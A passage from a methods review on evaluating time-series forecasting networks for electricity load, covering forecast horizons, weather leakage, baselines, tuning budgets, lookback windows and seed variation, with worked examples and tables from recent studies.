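Errors usually grow with the horizon under both methods, because the load at the origin becomes a weaker predictor of later load. Recursive forecasting also compounds the model's mistakes. Suppose that when the load is above its usual level, the excess shrinks by 5% an hour on average, but the model's estimate is 10%. If the load is now 1 kW above normal, the forecast will be 0.05 kW too low after one hour and 0.26 kW too low after twelve.

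A direct model learns the twelve-hour relationship from loads twelve hours apart, so an error in its first-hour forecast does not carry into the twelfth. But a direct network usually fits near and distant hours with largely the same parameters, so improving the fit for one may worsen it for the other.

Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *To See Far, Look Close*, compared the two methods using eight networks designed for direct forecasting. They trained each network to output 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps. For longer forecasts they fed the output back in as a block, and for shorter ones they kept only the beginning. These are the MSEs of PatchTST and TimeBridge, another recent network, on ETTh1:

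| Hours tested | How the forecast was made | PatchTST | TimeBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Trained to output 96 hours | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| 96 | Trained to output 720 hours, first 96 kept | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| 720 | Trained to output 720 hours | 0.521 | 0.511 |
| 720 | Trained to output 96 hours, fed back in | 0.455 | 0.475 |

With the usual direct method, which predicts the whole horizon at once, PatchTST is more accurate than TimeBridge over 96 hours but less accurate over 720. When both networks instead forecast 96 hours at a time and feed each block back as input, PatchTST is more accurate over 720 hours as well. The ranking at 720 hours therefore depends on the forecasting method as well as the network.

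Training PatchTST to forecast 720 hours ahead raises its error over the first 96 hours by 18%. Ma and colleagues attribute such increases to a conflict during training. The adjustments that would improve forecasts for the near hours often have little in common with those that would improve forecasts for the distant hours, and the distant hours have more influence on the trained model.

The usual practice, training for exactly the horizon tested, gave the lowest error in 23.2% of cases on ETTh1 and 30.0% on Weather. Each case compares four training lengths, so any one of them would come first 25% of the time by chance. The size of the differences in error is better evidence. Forecasting 96 hours at a time and feeding each block back as input lowered the 720-hour error on ETTh1 by 12.7% for PatchTST and 13.9% for iTransformer, but the same approach raised iTransformer's error on Weather by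 8.5%.

*Temporal Horizons in Forecasting* seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that, for recursive models of dynamical systems, the best solutions for long training horizons also work well for short forecasts, while the best solutions for short training horizons do worse on long ones. It also proves that long-horizon training is harder because the error surface becomes rougher. The two findings can both be true because a long training horizon may be better in principle but worse in practice if training fails to find the good solution.

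### Error by horizon on UCI Electricity

One model can be more accurate than another one hour ahead and less accurate 24 hours ahead, even if both use the same method. Suppose model A relies mainly on the last few hours of load, and its MAE rises evenly from 0.20 kW at one hour to 0.60 kW at 24 hours. Model B relies on daily and weekly patterns, and its MAE rises evenly from 0.35 to 0.50 kW. Model A has the lower average MAE (0.400 against 0.425 kW), but model B is more accurate from the fifteenth hour on. For a forecast issued at midnight, those hours run from 14:00 to midnight and include the evening peak.

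*A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series* (2025) measured the error at each forecast step on ETTm2 and found that it rose steadily along the horizon for all models except xLSTM and Triformer. Brigato and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their study, report the MSE on UCI Electricity at several horizons, averaged over three training runs.

| Horizon | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
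|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.133 | **0.130** | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| 336 hours | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.165 | **0.163** |
| 720 hours | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.205 | **0.183** | 0.229 |

(Their row for 192 hours repeats the values for Weather, apparently by mistake.)

PatchTST is the most accurate model at 96 hours, TimeXer at 336 and TimeMixer at 720. TimeXer comes last at the other two horizons. PatchTST's lead at 96 hours is 0.8%, and TimeXer's lead over DLinear at 336 hours is only 0.4%. TimeMixer's lead at 720 hours is larger, at 10%, but the test period is equivalent to only about six independent windows of that length.

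The error reported for a 720-hour forecast is an average over all 720 hours, so it understates how quickly forecasts get worse. DLinear has an MSE of 0.163 for the 336-hour forecast and 0.203 for the 720-hour forecast. If the same trained network had made both forecasts, its MSE for hours 337 to 720 would be about 0.238, or 46% higher than for the first 336.

### Removing one horizon at a time

Brigato and colleagues also tested how much an overall ranking depends on the horizons in the average. They took six datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather and the exchange rates) and averaged the MSE over three of the four standard horizons, leaving out a different one each time:

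| Horizon removed | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models win across the four cases, mostly by tiny margins. TimeXer wins two, by 0.002 and 0.001, and iTransformer wins one, by 0.004. In these three cases, the best three models are within 2% of one another, so an author could reasonably call them equal.

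DLinear's win is larger, at 0.022, but it comes from the exchange rates. Its MSE on that dataset is 2.21 at 336 days, which makes up 22% of the sum of its 24 results. Removing the 336-day horizon takes DLinear from last place to first. At 720 days its MSE is only 0.57, while those of the other three models are between 1.46 and 1.64. Exchange rates are unlikely to be much easier to predict two years ahead than one. The test period has room for only two separate 720-day forecasts, so DLinear's result there may be luck.

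Without the exchange rates, PatchTST ranks first in all four cases in the same published results, by 2% to 3%. The experiment therefore shows that one dataset with very large errors can distort an average over horizons, as MotorImagery distorted the average over datasets. It is weaker evidence that the choice of horizon changes the ranking on load data, for which the results on UCI Electricity alone are more relevant.

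### Horizons that match decisions

Suppose a grid operator decides at noon which power stations will run the next day. This decision needs a forecast only for midnight to midnight, which is 13 to 36 hours ahead. The shortest standard horizon on UCI Electricity is 96 hours, so only a quarter of the hours included in the average error are relevant to the operator. At a horizon of 720 hours, the share is 3%.

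Other decisions need different horizons, and sometimes a different resolution. A home battery controller may need the next few hours in 15-minute steps. Someone planning a repair for next month needs to know roughly how high demand will get during the week of the repair, but hardly needs the load at 19:00 on a particular Thursday. An hourly forecast for the next 30 days could have a low MSE and still get the weekly peak wrong.

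Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that in energy planning, a stable estimate of the trend may be more useful than a close match to short-term fluctuations. They propose judging forecasts partly by how useful they are for decisions, though they don't test this on load. Authors can keep the standard table, since one average over fixed horizons is easier to compare across papers, and add the error for the hours that matter to a user they specify.

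### Observed and forecast weather

Many load models use temperature as an input. Unlike calendar inputs such as the weekday, future temperature has to be forecast. A test that uses the temperature measured later therefore leaks information that no operator could have when making the forecast. This leakage matters more at longer horizons because weather forecasts get worse further ahead.

Suppose demand on a grid changes by $b$ megawatts per degree, temperature forecasts have a typical error of $\tau$ degrees, and all other causes together give an RMSE of $\sigma$. If these errors are independent, a model that takes the temperature forecast at face value has

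$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma=800$ MW and $b=500$ MW per degree, the results are:

| Temperature input | Typical temperature error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Measured later | 0 degrees | 800 MW |
| Forecast one day ahead | 1 degree | 943 MW |
| Forecast ten days ahead | 3 degrees | 1,700 MW |
| Normal temperature for the season | 2.5 degrees | 1,484 MW |

In a test with measured temperatures, the weather model seems far more accurate at every horizon than one that assumes normal temperatures. In real use, it would still be more accurate one day ahead but less accurate ten days ahead.

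The remedy is to train and test with archived weather forecasts, using only those issued before each forecast origin. The model can then learn to rely less on forecasts for distant days. If no archive exists, the author can run the model once with measured temperatures and once without temperatures. The error with archived forecasts would probably fall between the two errors. Neither UCI Electricity nor the Sceaux file contains weather data, so authors who add temperatures should name the source and say whether the values are measurements or forecasts.

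### What to report

An author should give the length of a step in minutes or hours, state whether the forecasts are recursive or direct, and report the error at each horizon separately. For a day-ahead forecast of hourly load, that means 24 errors per model, which fit in one plot. The plot should show the error in each hour, not the running average up to that hour.

If the paper also ranks models by a single average, the author should fix the horizons and their weights before running the test. Even with equal weights, four standard horizons can be averaged in 15 different combinations, and an author who chooses after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. Brigato and colleagues note that one established benchmark, BasicTS+, evaluates long-term forecasts only at 336 steps, while another, TFB, reports four horizons but bases its analysis of dataset characteristics on 96 steps.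 In Brigato and colleagues' own results on UCI Electricity, TimeXer ranks first at 336 steps and last at 96.

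## Baselines, tuning and the lookback window

Authors also choose which baselines to compare a new network against and how carefully to tune them. A weak baseline, or a strong one that is poorly tuned, increases the new network's measured advantage.

### Four simple baselines

A comparison of load forecasts needs four simple baselines: the last value, a seasonal naive forecast, a linear regression and gradient-boosted trees. The examples here use the Sceaux house, with a forecast origin at midnight and a 24-hour horizon.

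The last-value forecast repeats the latest reading for every later hour, $\hat y_{t+h}=y_t$. A forecast made at midnight therefore repeats a night-time load and misses the evening peak. It is a strong baseline only for horizons of a few minutes.

The seasonal naive forecast copies the last known day or week. The daily version carries Friday's pattern over to Saturday and Sunday's to Monday. The weekly version copies the right weekday, but from a week with different weather. Either can be more accurate, so a paper should report both.

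Both versions also copy random variation. Suppose the load in each hour of the week is a fixed value plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weekly copy contains last week's noise and the target contains this week's, so its RMSE is $\sigma\sqrt2$. Averaging the same hour over the past $n$ weeks gives

$$\text{RMSE}=\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1n},$$

which is $1.12\,\sigma$ for four weeks. A network that learned only the average week would approach $\sigma$ and beat the weekly copy by 29%. For a noisy load such as a single house, a lead of that size over the seasonal naive forecast is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything more.

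Linear regression sets a higher standard. For each target hour $h$ it computes

$$\hat y_{t+h}=a_h+\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} b_{h,k}\,y_{t-k}+c_h^\top z_{t+h},$$

where the $b_{h,k}$ are weights on the last $L$ readings and $z_{t+h}$ marks the weekday and any public holiday. With $L=168$, the regression can reproduce all the copies above. For example, a weight of 1 on the reading from the same hour last week, and 0 on everything else, gives the weekly copy. An ordinary least-squares fit therefore cannot have a larger squared error than these copies on the training data. It can have one on the test data, because about 175 weights per target hour can fit noise when the record has only about 1,150 training days. A penalty on large weights, with its strength chosen on validation data, reduces this problem.

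Gradient-boosted trees can use the same inputs but do not assume straight-line relationships. The procedure starts from the average load, say 1.1 kW, and fits a small decision tree to the errors. If the load in the tree's group for winter evenings averages 0.6 kW above the forecast, the procedure raises that forecast by a fraction of the gap, perhaps a tenth. It then fits the next tree to the new errors, and repeats this a few hundred times. Trees handle combinations of conditions well, such as a peak that occurs only on cold weekdays. If the load keeps rising, their forecasts cannot go far above the values in the training data, so it often helps to forecast the change from last week instead of the load itself.

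Each baseline can rule out a different simple explanation for a network's accuracy, provided it has the same inputs as the network:

| Baseline the network beats | What the win suggests |
|---|---|
| Last value | The network uses more than the current load |
| Daily and weekly copies | It does more than repeat the pattern, though averaging out noise may be enough |
| Linear regression | It uses relationships that a weighted sum cannot represent |
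| Boosted trees | It offers something beyond a standard nonlinear method |

### Linear models against Transformers

The best-known case of a missing baseline concerns the early forecasting Transformers. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared them with models that use a single linear layer, which computes each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window. Between them, the linear models beat every Transformer tested. The best-known of these models, DLinear, splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each and adds the results.

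DLinear is close to the regression above, although it learns its weights gradually instead of in one calculation. Moretti and colleagues tested DLinear and linear regression on UCI Electricity with a 96-hour window. Both had an MSE of 0.195 when all clients shared one set of weights, and 0.184 when each client had its own.

Newer networks did better than the early Transformers. Moretti and colleagues compared several of them with linear models, using a lookback window of 336 hours. The MLP in the table is a plain network of a few layers, without attention. These are the MSEs on UCI Electricity:

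| Horizon | DLinear | One regression per client | MLP | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 192 hours | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| 336 hours | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.166 | 0.160 |
| 720 hours | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.197 |

PatchTST leads at every horizon, but its advantage over the separate regressions shrinks from 7% at 96 hours to 2% at 720. Part of this decline may come from the tuning, because the networks used their 96-hour settings at every other horizon. On the Weather data, the separate regressions had the lowest MSE of the ten models in the main comparison (0.144, against 0.147 for the next best).

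In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the earlier version of their study, Brigato, Morand and colleagues found DLinear slightly ahead of PatchTST on UCI Electricity on average. One difference is that Moretti and colleagues gave PatchTST calendar inputs, which its original version lacks and which lowered its error by 4% in a separate test. Together, the studies suggest that a modern network can beat a linear model on these data, but only by a few percent of MSE and not with every set-up.

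### When only the new model is tuned

Authors often tune their own model but run the others on default settings, or copy their scores from earlier papers.

Brigato and colleagues measured how much tuning helps DLinear on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96 steps. Its MSE was 0.198 with the settings that a common benchmark applies to every model, and 0.168 after tuning, which is 15% lower. Papers by other groups reported 0.195 or 0.196 with shared settings and 0.176 with tuning, so the effect does not depend on one group's code.

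A 15% change is large for this field. In the same study, the best and worst of the five tuned models differed by about 8% on Weather, averaged over four horizons. A paper that left DLinear on the shared settings could therefore report an improvement larger than any difference between these models after tuning. The 15% figure comes from one model, one dataset and one horizon. Brigato and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and other models may gain less from tuning.

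The shared settings could disadvantage some models, even though they looked fair because every model used them. The lookback window, for example, was 96 steps, and DLinear's developers had warned that the model could not fit the data well with windows shorter than 336 steps. Brigato and colleagues tuned the window, the learning rate and the model size. They ran 40 trials, chose the settings with the lowest validation error and then trained the final model with three different random seeds.

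TimeMixer's lead in the paper that introduced it also shrank when its developers tuned the competing models. By Brigato and colleagues' count, it had the lowest MSE in 93.8% of cases with shared settings and in 81.2% after a hyperparameter search for every model. When Brigato and colleagues ran their own search, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performed about equally well.

Other papers vary the window only for the new model. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of a method called IRPA tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for it but kept all the baselines at 96 steps. Readers of such a comparison cannot tell whether IRPA or the longer window lowered the error.

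### Why the lookback window matters for load

For hourly load, a window of 96 steps covers four days. Suppose a model without calendar inputs has to forecast an office's load for the next day. A window from Monday to Thursday and one from Tuesday to Friday both contain four working days, but the first is followed by a Friday and the second by a Saturday. The model can distinguish the two windows only by small differences between working days. With a window of 168 hours or more, it also receives the load from the same weekday last week.

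Two results from Moretti and colleagues fit this explanation. Lengthening the window on UCI Electricity from 96 to 336 hours cut DLinear's MSE by 27%, from 0.193 to 0.140. It cut the MSE of a plain Transformer with calendar inputs by only 5%, from 0.136 to 0.129. DLinear's error was 42% higher than the Transformer's with the short window and 9% higher with the long one. DLinear had calendar inputs too, but they hardly helped it, probably because it can only add a fixed correction for each weekday and cannot combine the weekday with the recent load.

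Longer windows also have drawbacks. A linear model needs a weight for every extra input hour, which makes it more likely to fit noise, and attention needs more memory. The best length therefore depends on the model and the amount of training data.

Abdelmalak and colleagues tested the effect of the lookback window by tuning it for every model. They used six models on seven standard datasets, including UCI Electricity, and on six simulated physical and biological systems. Where possible, they tested each model in two variants, for a total of ten. The channel-independent variant forecasts each series from its own past alone, and the channel-dependent variant also uses the past of the other series.

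The search ran 20 trials for each variant, dataset and horizon. It varied the lookback window (96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps), the learning rate and other settings, and kept the combination with the lowest validation MSE. The reported test errors are averages over five seeds, and the test evaluation included the last incomplete batch.

The preferred window varied widely. It was 96 steps in only 11% of cases for channel-independent models, but 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases for channel-dependent models. The shortest window listed for UCI Electricity is 192 hours, which contains a full week.

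The ranking can change with the window. On Weather, at a horizon of 96 steps, the channel-dependent version of Crossformer was clearly more accurate than that of TimeMixer with a 96-step window, but less accurate with a 336-step one. For UCI Electricity one can compare a fixed window in Moretti and colleagues' experiments with the tuned windows of Abdelmalak and colleagues, again at a horizon of 96 hours:

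| Model | MSE, window fixed at 96 hours | MSE, tuned window |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.193 | 0.135 (512 hours) |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.135 (720 hours) |

iTransformer's error is 20% lower than DLinear's with the short window, but the two models tie when their windows are tuned. The columns come from different code, so the comparison is rough, but Brigato and colleagues' tuned results are almost the same (0.133 for DLinear and 0.135 for iTransformer).

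Unequal windows also weaken the original case for linear models. Abdelmalak and colleagues point out that Zeng and colleagues gave DLinear a window of 336 steps but kept the Transformers at their default of 96. They had a reason, since the early Transformers gained little or even became less accurate with longer windows. That reason does not apply to PatchTST and other later networks, which can use a long history well.

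A utility with years of readings has no reason to withhold them from a model that can use them, so the lookback window can be tuned for each model. The objection that models should receive equal information is reasonable when the history is short, for instance for a customer who joined last week. Every model must still be scored on the same test hours. If a program takes every input from within the test period, a 720-hour window loses the first 720 hours as targets, while a 96-hour window loses only the first 96. Taking the earliest inputs from the end of the validation period avoids this and is not leakage.

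Abdelmalak and colleagues also recommend channel-dependent models when little history is available, because these models often do well with short windows. Their experiments do not test this recommendation directly, because even the models with a 96-step window were trained on the whole training period, which is about two years for UCI Electricity.

### Checking the Electricity scores

The main results table of Abdelmalak and colleagues gives iTransformer an average MSE of 0.220 on UCI Electricity, about a third higher than the 0.166 Brigato and colleagues found for the same model, dataset and four horizons. Both versions were carefully tuned, and the difference seems to come from a mistake in the table. The detailed results of Abdelmalak and colleagues list errors of 0.135, 0.151, 0.175 and 0.196 for iTransformer, which average 0.164.

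Three other averages for the same dataset also disagree with the detailed results:

| Variant | Average in the main table | Average of the four horizons |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, channel-independent | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| DLinear | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| TSMixer, channel-independent | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| iTransformer | 0.220 | 0.164 |
| TimeMixer, channel-independent | 0.173 | 0.166 |
| TimeMixer, channel-dependent | 0.260 | 0.176 |
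| Crossformer, channel-dependent | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Crossformer, channel-independent | 0.166 | 0.193 |

With the detailed results, iTransformer ranks fourth among the ten variants instead of ninth, and the four best variants are within about 3% of one another.

Some of Abdelmalak and colleagues' runs on the larger datasets ran out of memory, so they took those scores from the TimeMixer paper, sensibly choosing an experiment that had also tuned the window, and disclosed this. They mark as borrowed all four scores of the winner, the channel-independent PatchTST, and two of the channel-dependent Crossformer's. They mark none of iTransformer's four, so borrowing does not explain the 0.220. However, PatchTST's lead of 0.003 over DLinear is a difference between scores from two separate groups.

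The same problem affects PatchTST's overall first place. PatchTST had the lowest error on three of the seven datasets, and on two of those three, UCI Electricity and Traffic, all its scores were borrowed. Its four Traffic scores are identical to those of the channel-dependent TimeMixer. Two different models are very unlikely to match to three decimals at every horizon, so one set is probably a copying error.

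Equal budgets also do not guarantee that every search succeeds. DLinear's MSE on Weather is 0.374 at 96 steps, more than twice Brigato and colleagues' tuned value of 0.168 and higher than its own error at 720 steps (0.316). Either the search failed or someone mistyped the number. With the tuned value instead, DLinear would move from ninth to fourth on Weather. Authors can catch such cases by checking whether a model's error falls at a longer horizon or differs greatly from other groups' results.

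These mistakes make the paper's averages a poor basis for ranking models on UCI Electricity. The evidence on window lengths comes from the chosen settings, so the mistakes do not undermine it.

### Implementation choices behind an architecture's name

Even after the window and other settings are tuned, models still differ in ways that have little to do with their central ideas. Moretti and colleagues group these design choices into four kinds: whether clients share parameters, which extra inputs the model receives, how it processes time, and how it combines different series. A new model often differs from older ones in several of these, but its paper attributes the gain to just one.

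Moretti and colleagues therefore changed one choice at a time. The table shows some of their results on UCI Electricity, with a lookback window and a horizon of 96 hours each. The Transformer is a plain version they built for these tests.

| Change | Model | MSE before | MSE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add parameters specific to each client | TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 |
| | Transformer | 0.151 | 0.136 |
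| Add calendar inputs | Transformer | 0.155 | 0.136 |
| | iTransformer | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| | DLinear | 0.195 | 0.193 |
| Replace attention between clients with a plain layer | iTransformer | 0.148 | 0.149 |

Client-specific parameters lowered TimeMixer's error by 16%, and calendar inputs lowered the Transformer's by 12%. Attention between clients is the central idea of iTransformer, but removing it raised the error by less than 1%, and on solar data the error fell by 7%.

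Calendar inputs can also reverse a ranking. Without them, the plain Transformer has a higher error than Crossformer (0.155 against 0.141). If only the Transformer gets them, its error falls to 0.136, and a reader might wrongly attribute its lead to its architecture.

When Moretti and colleagues gave all the models the same inputs and a 336-hour window, the differences became small. PatchTST, TimeMixer, the MLP, the plain Transformer and two other networks had MSEs from 0.125 to 0.130, a range of about 4%. On these data, choices that papers often treat as details had several times the effect of the network type.

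Client-specific parameters help on some datasets and hurt on others. On Traffic, which records road use, they raised the plain Transformer's error from 0.392 to 0.417, so an author has to test a model both with and without them.

Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. The recurrent network's MSE on UCI Electricity is 0.147 in the main table, the worst of all the models, but 0.127 in a longer table for the same horizon, which would put it second. iTransformer with client-specific parameters has an MSE of 0.139 in one experiment and 0.148 in another with the same window, although the second followed a search for better settings. These discrepancies are larger than the gaps between the leading networks, but they do not affect the main argument much because most of the evidence compares two versions of one model within the same experiment.

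A claim that attention improves load forecasts needs a comparison in which attention is the only difference between the models. A fair test of complete models doesn't isolate attention in this way, though some researchers would argue that such a test is enough. Forecasting competitions test complete models, and Moretti and colleagues acknowledge that these competitions have produced progress.

None of these studies establishes how much the networks gain over the simplest methods. Moretti and colleagues include linear regression, and the simplest model in the other two studies is DLinear. None of the three tested a seasonal naive forecast or boosted trees.

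### Equal trials or equal computing time

A fair tuning budget can mean giving each model the same number of trials or the same computing time, and these two definitions can favour different models.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials favours models with few settings. In the search by Abdelmalak and colleagues, DLinear had only a learning rate and a lookback window to tune, so 20 trials were enough to try each of the five windows with four learning rates. Crossformer had nine settings, and trying just two values of each in every combination would take $2^9=512$ trials. The automatic search needs far fewer because it concentrates on promising combinations, but 20 trials still explore Crossformer's options much less thoroughly than DLinear's.

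Giving each model equal tuning time favours models that train quickly. On UCI Electricity, Moretti and colleagues measured about 19 milliseconds per training batch for DLinear, 34 for PatchTST and 98 for TimeMixer. If all three needed the same number of batches, 20 TimeMixer trials would take as long as about 57 PatchTST trials or 100 DLinear trials. The extra trials would help PatchTST more than DLinear, which has little left to tune after the first 20.

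The better rule depends on the claim. If the claim is about what each architecture can achieve, every model needs enough trials that further tuning would make little difference, even if some models take much longer. For advice to a small company with one graphics card, equal time is more realistic, and a model that runs out of memory on that card is not an option. In both cases, the author should report the number of trials, the range searched for each setting and the total computing time for every model, including the baselines.

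If each tuning trial picks settings at random, the chance that at least one of $k$ trials lands in the best 5% of the search range is $1-0.95^k$, which is 64% for 20 trials, 87% for 40 and 95% for 60. But the best 5% of a badly chosen range may still be poor. For example, a search that allows only 96-hour lookback windows will miss any benefit from a longer one.

### Error against tuning budget

Authors can avoid depending on a single tuning budget by plotting the best validation error so far against the number of trials. The curve never rises, because another trial can't make the best result worse.

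The order of the trials affects a single curve, since a lucky first trial makes it flat from the start. For random search one can average over all possible orders. Sort the validation errors of $N$ trials from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(N)}$. The expected best error among $k$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

because $v_{(i)}$ is the best of the $k$ only if the other $k-1$ come from the $N-i$ trials ranked after it. For four trials with errors of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.70 kW, the expected best is 0.57 kW after one trial, 0.517 after two, 0.505 after three and 0.50 after four. This average doesn't apply to searches that learn from earlier trials, such as those of Abdelmalak and colleagues and Brigato and colleagues. For them, the author has to repeat the whole search a few times and average the curves.

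In this invented example, a trial takes one minute for a simple model and five minutes for a network:

| Trials | Simple model, best validation MAE | Network, best validation MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 kW | 0.62 kW |
| 5 | 0.46 kW | 0.49 kW |
| 20 | 0.45 kW | 0.44 kW |
| 100 | 0.45 kW | 0.43 kW |

After 20 tuning trials each, the network's error is 0.01 kW lower than the simple model's. After 25 minutes each, the simple model has completed 25 trials and the network only five, so the simple model's error is 0.04 kW lower. After 500 minutes each, the network again has the lower error. The curves show all three results, so readers can look up the one that matches their own resources.

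The curves should use validation errors only. If authors computed the test error for every trial, they could pick the budget at which their own model looks best.

A curve also shows whether a model was tuned enough. If a baseline's error is still falling at the last trial, more tuning might close the gap, so the author should extend the search before ranking the models.

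## Variation between training runs

Even after a fair search has fixed a model's settings, its test error varies randomly between training runs. An author who trains each model once therefore compares one draw from each model's range of possible errors.

### Where chance enters

The random seed normally controls the starting weights, the order of the training batches, and dropout. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

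Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round after each addition and the order of a sum therefore matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. A graphics card splits long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *TinyCast* (2026), which introduces a small pretrained forecasting model, warns that a rerun may differ in the last bits for this reason. Thousands of weight updates can enlarge such differences. The number format also matters. Switching from 16-bit arithmetic on a graphics card to 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor changed TinyCast's scores by about 0.001 in two cases.

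Random hyperparameter search adds more variation, because two searches try different settings and may select different ones. Each trial is also a single training run, so a setting may be selected because that run happened to score well. Retraining the final model with new seeds varies its result but doesn't change which setting was selected.

Some published code fixes the random seed. *AROpt* (2026), which proposes a training method, keeps the seed 2023 from earlier code in its main experiments so that the comparison with previous work is paired. A fixed seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it does not make the result more typical. Sharing a seed can give two versions of one network the same starting weights, but it does not equalize the effect of chance on two different architectures, because their weights differ in number and arrangement.

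### Why the best of several runs misleads

Some authors train a model several times and report the lowest test error. If the errors follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected lowest error of $k$ runs is

$$\mu-c_k\,\sigma,\qquad c_3=0.85,\quad c_5=1.16,\quad c_{10}=1.54.$$

The benefit is proportional to $\sigma$, so unstable models gain most. In this invented example, the unstable model is worse on average but looks better by its best run:

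| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MSE | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Expected best of 3 runs | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| Expected best of 10 runs | 0.167 | 0.163 |

A utility can't pick the run with the lowest test error, because it doesn't know in advance which run will best forecast future load. It could train ten networks and keep the one with the lowest validation error. This is legitimate, but it takes ten times as much training, and a fair comparison would apply the same procedure to every other model.

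Brigato and colleagues report both the mean and the best of three runs. These are their MSEs on UCI Electricity, averaged over four horizons, with the best run chosen separately at each horizon:

| Model | Mean of three | Best of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.1616 | 0.1615 | 0.1% |
| PatchTST | 0.1640 | 0.1634 | 0.4% |
| iTransformer | 0.1655 | 0.1620 | 2.1% |
| TimeXer | 0.1695 | 0.1645 | 2.9% |

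PatchTST ranks above iTransformer on the mean across runs but below it on the best run. DLinear leads on both measures, but its lead over iTransformer shrinks from 2.4% on the mean to 0.3% on the best run.

### How large the variation is

Several recent papers repeat their training with different seeds, including *AROpt*, *LeapTS* (2026), *OrangeTree* (2026), and *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The last paper proposes a method, TimeFT, and compares it with others, including EntroPE, a Transformer.

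| Source | Model and data | Runs | MSE and reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeapTS* | LeapTS, UCI Electricity | 5 | 0.118 ± 0.000 (95% confidence interval) |
| Tian and colleagues | TimeFT, UCI Electricity | 3 | 0.165 ± 0.004 |
| Tian and colleagues | EntroPE, UCI Electricity | 3 | 0.177 ± 0.007 |
| *OrangeTree* | OrangeTree, ETTm1 | 5 | 0.366, standard deviation 0.001 |
| *OrangeTree* | OrangeTree, ETTh1 | 5 | 0.432, standard deviation 0.008 |
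| *AROpt* | AROpt, Weather | 5 | standard deviation mostly below 0.005 |

Seed variation on UCI Electricity is negligible for LeapTS, but the reported spread for TimeFT and EntroPE is 2% to 4% of the error. That is large for this dataset, where only about 5% separated four tuned models in Brigato and colleagues' study.

The effect of seed variation on a comparison can depend on the dataset. OrangeTree's average lead over the next-best model is 0.006 on ETTh1, less than one standard deviation, and 0.011 on ETTm1, or eleven standard deviations. If its errors on ETTh1 are normally distributed across runs, nearly one run in four would have scored worse than the next-best model's published result. *OrangeTree* notes that ETTh1 is a relatively small dataset. Seed variation may therefore be larger for the single house in Sceaux than for the 321 Portuguese clients, though none of these papers tests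 this.

A spread estimated from a few runs is uncertain. Two of TinyCast's training runs differed by 0.0002 on its main score, but adding the third widened the range to 0.0009. For errors that follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured one with three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

### What a ± sign means

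On UCI Electricity, Tian and colleagues report an MSE of 0.165 ± 0.004 for TimeFT and 0.170 ± 0.003 for its rival TimeMosaic. If the values after the ± are standard deviations over $k$ runs, the usual $t$ statistic for the difference is

$$t=\frac{0.170-0.165}{\sqrt{(0.004^2+0.003^2)/k}}=\frac{0.005}{0.005/\sqrt k}=\sqrt k.$$

The table of results by seed does not define the ±, and it could also stand for a standard error (the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt k$) or for half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The three readings lead to different conclusions:

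| Meaning of ± | $t$ with 3 runs (2.8 needed) | $t$ with 5 runs (2.3 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Standard error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The numbers in brackets are the thresholds for significance at the usual 5% level. Tian and colleagues state in a checklist that they repeated their experiments three times. If the ± is a standard deviation, as is common, TimeFT's lead is not significant. Six runs with the same means and standard deviations would have been enough for significance, so the result does not show that the models are equally good.

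The next-best model on this dataset after TimeFT is TimeFilter, with an MSE of 0.167. The seed table does not include TimeFilter, so readers cannot check TimeFT's smaller lead of 0.002 over it.

### Runs that fail

Sometimes a training run fails to learn the task, rather than ending slightly above or below the average. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, trained several networks with five seeds each to forecast one series from its own past and from related variables. On the Weather data, iTransformer failed on two of the five seeds at each of the three learning rates they tried. CrossLinear, another network, failed on two of five seeds each for Belgian and French electricity prices, and on three of five for Weather.

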